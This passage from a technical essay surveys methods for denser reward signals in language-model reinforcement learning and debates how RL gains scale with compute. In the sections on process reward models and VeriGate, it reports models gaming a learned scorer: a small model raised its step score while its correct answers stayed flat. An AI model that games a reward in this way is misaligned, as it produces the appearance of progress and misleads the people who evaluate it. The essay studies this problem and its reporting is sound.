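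In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, restarts slowed each training step but reduced total training time. With nine restarts per point, each step took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But the larger model needed 2.8 times fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on competition maths, and the smaller one needed nine times fewer. Total training time fell by a factor of 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller. Using nine restarts instead of three or one raised accuracy and saved time overall.

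These models wrote short answers by the standards of today's reasoning models, and the compute needed for restarts grows with both the number of steps and the length of each continuation. Restarting an agent is harder than restarting a maths answer, which is only text. A coding agent, for example, has also changed files and started programs, and the system must restore all of that before each restart.

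### Learned value functions

PPO's value network avoids restarts by predicting the chance of success at every token. It has to be trained, and it needs one extra pass over each answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the network and its training state take 112 gigabytes of memory.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested these predictions against the results of 256 restarts from each point. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, which by the usual measure meant it was well trained. But for most of the training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Restarts picked the best step far more reliably.

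The two results are compatible because a network can explain most of the variation in rewards by recognising which problems are hard. That does not help it compare two steps in the same solution, which credit assignment requires. The network's errors also grew towards the end of an answer, while the errors from restarts shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the network can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but that later steps vary too much for this.

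This may explain why GRPO, which has no value network, performs so well compared with PPO. GRPO does not assign credit within an answer, but PPO's value network was contributing little to that. The evidence comes from two fairly small models, and a better value network might assign credit more accurately.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Whether a step is correct is also hard to decide, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned scorer can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without improving its answers. Retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the whole system.

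DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing the best of several finished answers or for guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits did not justify the extra computation. DeepSeek added that its failures do not mean such methods cannot work.

DeepSeek also tried tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, in which a value network guides which moves to explore. A text can continue in far more ways than a Go game can, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each point. The search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was again the weak part, and DeepSeek could not make it improve from round to round as AlphaGo's had.

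### Using step scores only when every answer fails

Agrawal and colleagues designed VeriGate to limit the damage from a faulty scorer. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate does exactly what GRPO does. If every answer is right, it makes no correction. It uses a process reward model only if every answer is wrong. Each token then gets the sum of the scores from its own step to the end of the answer, and the algorithm normalises these sums across the group.

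All-wrong groups are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got every answer wrong in 45.6% of groups on one set of maths problems and in 82.9% on a harder set. After one pass through the problems with GRPO, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of relative gains, which look larger when starting scores are small. For example, the larger model went from solving two of 30 AIME problems to solving three, which counts as a 50% gain. In percentage points, average accuracy on six tests rose by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

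The comparisons for the smaller model are more informative than the headline figure:

| Reward | Average accuracy on six tests, per cent |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Step scores only, multiplied into one score per answer | 10.0 |
| Step scores only, kept separate | 21.7 |
| Verdicts, with one combined step score if all answers fail | 26.7 |
| Verdicts, with separate step scores if all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

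Replacing the verifier with the process reward model worked badly for the small model. During training on hard problems, its combined step score rose rapidly while its rate of correct answers stayed nearly flat. A second process reward model gave those answers an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the one used in training, which confirmed that the small model was gaming the reward. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the same replacement lowered average accuracy by only about one point.

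Nearly two thirds of VeriGate's gain over GRPO remains when each failed answer gets a single combined score. Most of the gain therefore came from having any signal on the hardest problems, and less from placing it on the right steps. Dr. GRPO also reached 26.6% without step scores. It only removes GRPO's divisions by answer length and standard deviation. VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO comes entirely from one of the six tests.

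Summing the scores of all later steps could also reward padding if the scores are positive, as the per-step reward did in the Stanford course project.

### Hiding and shuffling steps

A process reward can come from comparing the model's output with an existing solution, rather than from a learned scorer. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) turns existing solutions into two kinds of exercises. In the first, a program hides formulas or theorem names and the model tries to fill them in. The reward is the average match with the originals. In the second, the program shuffles the steps and the model tries to restore their order. The reward is the share of steps it puts in their original position.

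The model first trains on these exercises alone and then on ordinary problems with a final reward. The exercises need no checkable final answer, so the first stage can also use proofs, which a simple verifier cannot grade.

For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on a single attempt was 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points higher than with GRPO alone. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the gains were 0.5 to 1.3 points. The headline improvement of 9.86% is a relative gain. On one test, the larger model's chance of solving a problem within eight attempts fell from 17.3% to 15.4%.

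Part of these gains may come simply from adding a stage of training. The exercises also depend on stronger models, since OpenAI's o3-mini cleaned up some of the solutions and a version of DeepSeek-R1 marked the formulas and divided the solutions into steps. The rewards are hard to game but crude. If the model moves the first of six steps to the end and leaves the rest in order, it earns 0 because all six are in the wrong position.

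### A stronger model scores every token

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from answers that a stronger teacher has written. The student then never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token:

advantage of a token = log p(token) under the teacher − log p(token) under the student

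Both models compute each token's probability from the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.69. The training algorithm uses these per-token advantages in place of the single advantage from the verifier. The teacher generates no text, so it can process the whole answer in one pass.

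In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model has to work out how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It treats the problem as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin a misguided line of reasoning. The final wrong answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows from everything before it.

The reported savings are large, but they depend on the comparison:

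| Compared with | Reported saving | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning on teacher answers that already exist | 9 times less computation | The fine-tuning result is an extrapolation |
| More fine-tuning, including the cost of writing those answers | 30 times less computation | The same |
| Reinforcement learning of a Qwen3 model | 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920 | The cost of training the teacher |
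| The lab's own reinforcement learning run | 50 to 100 times less computation | The run itself, which produced the teacher |

In the Qwen team's comparison, which Thinking Machines Lab cites, the distilled model also scored higher on AIME 2024, at 74.4% against 67.6% with reinforcement learning.

For its own comparison, the lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which matched the teacher in fewer than ten updates. Distillation reduced computation even more than it reduced the number of updates, because it used smaller batches and shorter answers. The teacher can score an incomplete answer, whereas a verifier can only score one that reaches a final result.

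This experiment isolates the effect of denser scores well, since the student learns exactly what reinforcement learning had found. But distillation does not reduce the compute needed to discover it. If the original run takes 100 units of compute, distillation adds one or two for the first model with the new ability, and saves compute only from the second model onward. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as using most of its compute on search, and distillation as a shortcut to what the search found.

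*DeepSeek-R1* draws a similar conclusion from ordinary distillation. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model did much better on every test when it was trained on R1's answers instead. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but a company that already has the strongest model has no teacher to distil from. DeepSeek also says that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs.

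In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend that when checked problems are scarce, final rewards be used on models that can discover better behaviour, and a teacher's token scores be used to transfer that behaviour to other models.

Later work has also found weaknesses in the method. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* reports that token-by-token scoring is brittle on long tasks. One possible reason is that a weak student reaches situations the teacher has rarely encountered, where the teacher's probabilities are unreliable. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues consider it an open question when the teacher's signal helps and when it harms.

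### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Moving towards a better model should make the student better, but Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that it can do the opposite. Their argument needs only three possible answers: an excellent one, a mediocre one and a bad one. The probabilities below are invented to show the effect. The last two columns show the student after one small update with each of two loss functions:

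| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after usual update | Student after proposed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 14% | 15% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48% | 54% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 49% | 38% | 32% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The teacher is better on average, but it almost never gives the mediocre answer. The usual loss, reverse KL, compares the logarithms of the student's and teacher's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes the mediocre answer, which the student gives 60 times as often as the teacher. Training then shifts probability away from the mediocre answer, and much of it ends up on the bad one.

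If training continued until the student matched the teacher exactly, the average reward would still reach 0.505. The temporary loss matters more when the teacher keeps changing or training stops early.

The proposed loss trains the student to predict the token the teacher would choose next at points in the student's own answers. To a first approximation, each small update raises the average reward in proportion to how much the teacher outperforms the student. This version needs only samples from the teacher, not its probabilities, so the teacher could be a human expert.

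The same paper criticises methods that judge each token only by the disagreement between teacher and student at that token. Suppose there is little disagreement at an early token, but that token leads to a point where the student goes badly wrong. These methods penalise only the later tokens, so the student keeps making the early choice. In a two-step example, training with such local scores ends at an average reward of 1/3, while also counting future disagreement reaches 2/5. Thinking Machines Lab tried including future disagreement and saw no improvement, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in real training.

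### The model as its own teacher

A model can often find a mistake once it sees the error message, even if it could not avoid the mistake in the first place. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this to do without a stronger teacher. Their method, SDPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. The verifier checks them and returns whatever it can, such as "division by zero" and a line number.
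3. The same model reads the problem again, this time together with the error message, a right answer from the same group, or both. It then recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the extra information, towards these new ones.

The advantage of a token is the logarithm of its new probability minus the logarithm of its old one. In one example, the model writes a short function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. The new probabilities differ from the old ones mainly where the code sets the end of the range. The model does not generate any new text to compute these probabilities, so the extra computation is small.

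On recent competitive programming problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27.9% to 41.2%. SDPO reached 48.8%, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. Hübotter and colleagues also tested what the self-teacher needs to see. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 60 training steps in the last column:

| Information for the self-teacher | Self-teacher before training | Model after training |
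|---|---|---|
| Output from running the code | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A right answer from the same group | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

When SDPO had only the group's right answers to learn from, it did about as well as GRPO, which learns from the same verdicts. Most of its lead on these problems therefore seems to come from the error messages. The placement of the signal also matters. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into a single number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO but did clearly worse than with a separate advantage for each token.

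SDPO can also work when the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, by using right answers as the feedback for wrong ones. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% accuracy after five hours of training, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. About 70% of that difference comes from one case, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on chemistry questions, where SDPO reached GRPO's five-hour accuracy in 50 minutes. Across the other nine combinations of model and subject, SDPO's average lead was about one point, and GRPO scored higher in three. But SDPO's answers were less than a third as long on average, which saves computation in training and whenever someone uses the model.

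A model can surpass the self-teacher it starts with. In the programming experiment, the trained model scored 48.3%, compared with 42.5% for its original self-teacher. The self-teacher improves along with the model because they share parameters. But when the self-teacher immediately copied every change in the model, training eventually broke down. Hübotter and colleagues prevented this by updating the self-teacher more slowly.

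The model must be capable enough to use the feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Mixing SDPO's and GRPO's advantages helped a very small model but slightly hurt a larger one. The advantages from a self-teacher are also biased, because they depend on the model's predictions given the feedback, not on whether the answer would have succeeded. In Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's longer runs, SDPO's results on biology questions dropped sharply after about 100 steps, while their own method was more stable.

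Error messages are most valuable when the model has never succeeded, because even failed programs can produce different messages. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on one very hard programming problem at a time, using problems that it solved less than 3% of the time even when given 64 attempts. With SDPO, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as it needed when it just kept trying.

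*Self-Distilled Reasoner* gives another reason to use a self-teacher. GRPO typically needs eight or more answers to each problem because it learns by comparing them. A self-teacher that has seen a correct solution can score a single answer without comparing it to others.

### Critiques and environment output

The feedback can also be a written critique from a person or another model. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which the model reads a critique of its first attempt and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the improved answer on its first attempt, without the critique. Each episode takes more compute than in SDPO because the model generates a new answer instead of only rescoring the old one, but it also gets an example of a complete correction.

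The second attempt comes from a different prompt, so an exact update needs the same unstable weighting as training on outdated answers. A critique can also be wrong, and a model that learns to satisfy a critic may be exploiting its flaws, as can happen with a process reward model.

Training could also use the output that agents receive from their environment. If a coding agent runs 50 commands and gets back 200 tokens each time, learning to predict this output would add 10,000 training targets to the episode. The extra computation would be small, because the model already processes these tokens.

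But much of that output is useless for the task. File listings, times and version numbers are hard to predict and rarely affect the result. An agent can also learn to predict that a command will fail without learning which command would work. The method teaches the agent about its environment, but the agent still has to learn from the final reward which actions are worth taking.

### Where the extra information comes from

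Only some of these methods bring in information that the final rewards do not contain:

| Method | Outside information beyond the final rewards | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | Judgements by people | Labour |
| Process reward model | Whatever its training labels contained | The model can game it |
| Restarts | More verdicts, but no new kind of information | Computation |
| Learned value function | None | Poor at comparing steps |
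| Hidden and shuffled steps | Reference solutions | Someone must supply the solutions |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's knowledge | The teacher must already have the ability |
| Self-distillation with right answers from the group | None | Weak models make poor teachers |
| Self-distillation with error messages | Output from running the answer | Weak models make poor teachers |
| Written critiques | The critic's knowledge | Critiques can be wrong |
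| Predicting the environment | Everything the environment returns | Much of it is irrelevant |

Restarts are a borderline case. Each continuation gets a new grade, but once the model has found the answer to a maths problem, more restarts show only where it tends to go wrong. That can still be very useful because, as in the coin-flip example, an algorithm can gain a lot from using the same rewards better.

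The source of the labels also matters more than the name of the method. A process reward model adds human knowledge if it is trained on human labels. If its labels come from restarts, it adds no information beyond the verdicts, though it allows the results of those restarts to be reused with little compute. Likewise, a critique adds outside information if its author has run the code or knows the solution, but not if the model only rereads its own answer.

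## How gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute

A company can run more episodes instead of getting more signal from each one. This takes more compute, and the pace of progress depends on how much the extra compute improves the model.

Researchers usually plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute. A straight line on this plot means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, which is the slope. If one use of compute has half the slope of another, it takes twice as many tenfold increases to get the same gain, for example 10,000 times as much compute instead of 100 times.

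### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against inference compute, which the model uses to answer questions. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated that each axis covers a factor of about 100. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a revised version from November, includes a later copy of the charts with relative numbers that confirm this estimate.

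A third chart, from the launch of o3, shows accuracy during the training of both models. The table gives Ord's readings and what they imply:

| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
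| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400 times |

Ord describes the training slope as almost exactly half the inference slope and rounds the last two figures to 10,000. The inference slope is fairly common. He found the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. However, he notes that with other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

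Ord also compared successive OpenAI models. According to his rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use √10 (roughly three) times as many tokens per answer. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. On one test of software repairs and one of science questions, o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. But this second comparison supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which Ord infers from the pattern itself. Better training data or a better pretrained model could also explain part of either gap.

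Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer answers. Ord compared Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, the non-reasoning model that Anthropic probably started from. At equal length, Sonnet 3.7's answers were only slightly better, but it could make good use of answers about 30 times as long, and these brought most of the improvement. OpenAI's training charts don't separate the two effects, so some of the gain they show from training may come from longer answers.

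### From a slope to a factor of a million

Ord then estimated how much reinforcement learning would match one step in the GPT series, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His calculation combines three estimates:

| Step in the argument | Figure | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT step, in pretraining compute | 100 times | The figure is approximate, and each step also brought better data and methods |
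| The same gain from inference compute | 1,000 times | Ord takes it from two studies of 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models, one of them about board games |
| The same gain from reinforcement learning | 1,000² = 1,000,000 times | It assumes that the slopes from OpenAI's charts hold over six tenfold increases and on other tasks |

The result is very sensitive to errors in the slopes. Using the 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute from the first training chart, rather than exactly half of 30, gives about 280,000. Assuming instead that inference compute is as effective as pretraining compute gives 10,000. Ord calls his figure an educated guess, and used it to forecast that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further.

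### Why a constant penalty does not flatten the line

Ord wrote that this poor scaling "fits with the extreme information inefficiency" of reinforcement learning. In his earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimated that training on long agent tasks offers about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining.

A reader objected that such a penalty cannot explain a shallow slope. Suppose accuracy rises with compute C as

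accuracy = a + b × log₁₀ C

and reinforcement learning gets only 1/10,000 as much out of each operation. Its accuracy is then

a + b × log₁₀(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀ C

The penalty lowers the line by 4b but leaves its slope at b. Reinforcement learning therefore needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach any given accuracy, but a further hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy by the same amount in both. The line would be flatter only if the information gained per operation fell faster over the course of reinforcement learning than it does in pretraining.

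The reader suggested three reasons this might happen. First, each verdict carries less information as the pass rate approaches 100%, though pretraining has a similar problem and harder tasks can help in both cases. Second, episodes get longer as tasks get harder, which is more clearly a disadvantage for reinforcement learning. Third, the model may overfit the training problems, so further training on them improves test performance less. Better and more varied problems would reduce overfitting, and companies have more reason to pay for them once compute becomes the larger expense.

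The reader guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. On that guess, one GPT step takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, rather than a million times as much. Ord agreed that a constant penalty would not explain the slope.

### How growing episodes could halve the slope

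Ord then took up the suggestion about episode length. Answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew roughly in a straight line during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 after 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, n, then total compute grows with its square:

C ∝ n × average length ∝ n²

So 100 times as much compute buys only 10 times as many episodes. If accuracy rises by b points for every tenfold increase in episodes, then

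accuracy = a + b × log₁₀ n = a′ + (b/2) × log₁₀ C

where a′ is another constant. The slope against compute is half the slope against episodes. More generally, if length grows as nᵏ, the slope is divided by k + 1.

R1-Zero's answers did not start at zero length, so the effect on that run is somewhat smaller. With the figures above, going from 800 steps to 8,000 took about 51 times as much compute, not 100 times, which would reduce the slope to 58% of its value against episodes. (This leaves out attention, which makes long answers more expensive still.)

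Halving the slope explains only part of Ord's million-fold estimate. For the same gain, he estimates that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, and inference needs 1.5 times as many as pretraining, so reinforcement learning needs three times as many as pretraining. Ord noted that longer episodes could account for the whole gap only if inference compute were as effective as pretraining compute.

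The calculation also assumes that a long episode teaches the model as much as a short one, which is probably too favourable to reinforcement learning because irrelevant tokens add noise to each update. Its other assumption, that longer answers bring no benefit of their own, is too unfavourable, since Ord finds that most of the gain comes from longer answers. Still, if longer episodes flatten the line, developers can make it steeper by keeping answers short, provided that this does not reduce accuracy too much.

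### Better algorithms can change the slope

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, questions Ord's evidence in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. The relative numbers in Ord's November version address part of this criticism, but the charts still cover only a few training runs by one company.

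Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can change the slope. It cites a chart in which ScaleRL, the training method of Khatri and colleagues, has more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable problems. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it trained o1 and o3, because reinforcement learning was still a small share of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks later improvements, especially better and more varied tasks, have probably made the slope steeper.

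If the training slope doubled, it would equal the inference slope, and Ord's figure for one GPT step would fall from 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning to 1,000 times as much. However, the ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable.

The exchange rate between training and inference also doesn't apply to every task. Epoch AI accepts that more inference is often cheaper when it's enough for a model to solve a task. But reinforcement learning has made possible some long tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before.

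### A curve with a ceiling

Accuracy cannot rise in a straight line forever, because it cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to their measurements, in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate before training and C is the compute so far. The other three numbers come from fitting the curve:

- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that training would approach with unlimited compute.
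- M is the midpoint, the compute at which training has made half of its total gain. A larger M moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis.
- B is the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 to the power of 1/B times as much compute.

For their standard run, an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the ceiling was 0.610, the midpoint 2,542 GPU-hours and the steepness 1.92. The model made about 11% of its total gain by a third of the midpoint and 89% by three times the midpoint. Other runs changed one thing at a time:

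| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint M, in GPU-hours | Steepness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 2,048 answers per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model, with 17 billion parameters active per token | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |
| Maths and code together, tested on code | 0.615 | 1,675 | 1.09 |

The larger model exceeded the smaller one's final pass rate with a sixth of the compute. The curve for code is less steep than for the standard maths run, so going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes about 56 times as much compute, compared with about 10 times for maths.

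Khatri and colleagues tested how well the curve predicts later training by running the version with 2,048 answers per update for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when pass rates rise in a different pattern. The second half followed the prediction closely. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% from the same data, but the run levelled off near 65%.

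This is good evidence for a ceiling but a weak test of the curve's exact shape. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% after 100,000. The predicted gain over the second half of training was therefore at most about three percentage points. Across three repeated runs, the ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction.

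The ceiling also depends on the method. Some methods that did well with little compute had lower ceilings, so researchers who compare methods only on short runs can pick the wrong one. The GRPO recipe in the chart that Epoch AI cites became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so its slower progress isn't due only to a difference in efficiency. But after Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into ScaleRL, undoing any one of them changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. It mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

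These curves are much steeper than OpenAI's. The standard run made most of its gain within a tenfold increase in compute, whereas the line in the o3 chart keeps rising over a 10,000-fold increase. A single S-curve from 0% to 100% would need a steepness of only about 0.33 to fit that line. The difference may be due to what changed during training. Khatri and colleagues kept the model, the 53,000 training problems and the limit on answer length fixed within each run, whereas OpenAI's line joins two models, and the company may also have added harder problems or allowed longer answers. A series of steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, can look like one shallow line.

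The ceiling therefore applies only to one model, one method and one set of problems. It does not show how much reinforcement learning could achieve if developers kept changing all three.

### How far a straight line can be extended

Many training runs stop long before the ceiling becomes visible. The middle of an S-curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line fits these runs about as well as an S-curve does. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested which formula makes better predictions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on 48,000 maths problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

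Over the first 200 updates, the straight line and the S-curve were often nearly indistinguishable, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Afterwards, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code began to level off. The S-curve predicted the second model's later results better on two maths tests, a planning test and the overall average, while the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

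Predictions were also more accurate for maths than for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training. Most earlier tests of such formulas, including those by Khatri and colleagues, used new problems from the same collection as the training problems. A curve that accurately predicts scores on such problems may still poorly predict scores on a different skill.

Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning mainly makes valid strategies more likely, and both formulas approximate this process over a limited range. If the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points, the approximation error stays below 1%. A good fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence that either formula holds over a longer one.

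The choice of curve matters a great deal for extrapolation. On the S-curve, the slope depends on how much of the total gain the model has already made. The slope is greatest at the halfway point, falls to 36% of that value when the model has made 90% of its gain, and falls to 4% at 99%. A straight line fitted to the middle of the curve does not show this decline. Ord assumes that OpenAI's points lie on the central part of a larger S-curve, but his factor of a million extends the slope over six tenfold increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions over less than a threefold increase in compute, and Cheng and colleagues over less than a doubling.

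### How pretraining affects the slope

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining that came before it. Ord's calculation leaves out this dependence, because it assumes that reinforcement learning can substitute for pretraining at a fixed rate.

Shen and colleagues used chess because systematic tests on large language models would be too expensive. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then on synthetic examples of reasoning in chess moves, and finally on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

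Most runs had not levelled off, so they fitted a straight line to each. They then related the height and slope of that line to the pretrained model:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here C is the compute for reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at C₀, and g gives the slope.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that the rankings by loss and by score matched exactly. The slope also rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Larger models improved slightly faster than smaller ones pretrained on the same number of tokens.

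Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern outside chess. They took 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining on mostly mathematical text, and trained each on maths problems. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and steeper slopes.

A slope measured on one company's models therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. If GPT-5 had a better pretrained model than o3, for example, it may also have gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and Ord's comparison of the two would mix both effects.

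The chess experiments also show how to divide a fixed compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. Shen and colleagues used their formula to estimate that the best share also rises with model size, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

Reinforcement learning can merit a large share of the compute budget even if its gains grow slowly. Suppose that the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning add up, that both rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that pretraining has three times the slope, as Ord's figures imply. The best split then gives reinforcement learning a quarter of the compute at any budget, because its first few tenfold increases take very little compute compared with another tenfold increase in pretraining. The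 chess figures agree with this split, but probably by coincidence, since the slope in the chess formula depends on pretraining.

The results also depend on the measure of success. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt. For all but the smallest model, it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that share more. Each slope also applies only to the range in which it was measured. On easy puzzles, strong models were already close to the maximum score, so their slopes looked small.

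### What the curves show about episode length

The compute axis combines the number of episodes, the tokens in each episode and the compute per token, so a run with many short episodes can end at the same point as a run with a few long ones. To separate these effects, an experiment has to vary episode length while keeping other things equal.

Khatri and colleagues did this with one pair of runs. They repeated the standard run, which allowed answers of about 14,000 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000:

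| Limit on answer length | Ceiling A | Midpoint M, in GPU-hours | Steepness B | Share of total gain after 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 93% |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 44% |

The higher limit moved the midpoint to 4.4 times as much compute but left the steepness almost unchanged. This agrees with the objection to Ord, because a penalty that stays constant during training should shift the curve to the right without flattening it. The run with longer answers started behind but eventually overtook the other, both on AIME and on new problems from the training collection.

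A model whose answers grow during training may move from the first curve towards the second. Its early episodes are short and use little compute, while later ones are longer and use more. Plotted against compute, its progress therefore looks slower than it would at constant length, but it can reach a higher ceiling. The halved slope in Ord's calculation and the benefit of longer answers would then both be effects of the same growth in length.

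The reason the midpoint moved so far is less clear. The length limit rose by a factor of 2.3. If an episode's noise and compute both grew in proportion to its length, the required compute would rise by a factor of about 5, close to the measured 4.4. This estimate is rough because the average length need not have risen by the same factor as the limit, and GPUs generate long answers less efficiently. The run with 2.7 times as many answers per update had almost the same midpoint as the run with the higher limit, even though it used the standard limit. More tokens per update may therefore explain much of the delay in both runs.

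The standard limit also kept answers from growing freely. When a model was still reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens, the software inserted an instruction to stop and answer. This may be one reason the curves are so steep. Growing answers can also end a run early if their length isn't controlled well enough. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers reached the limit.

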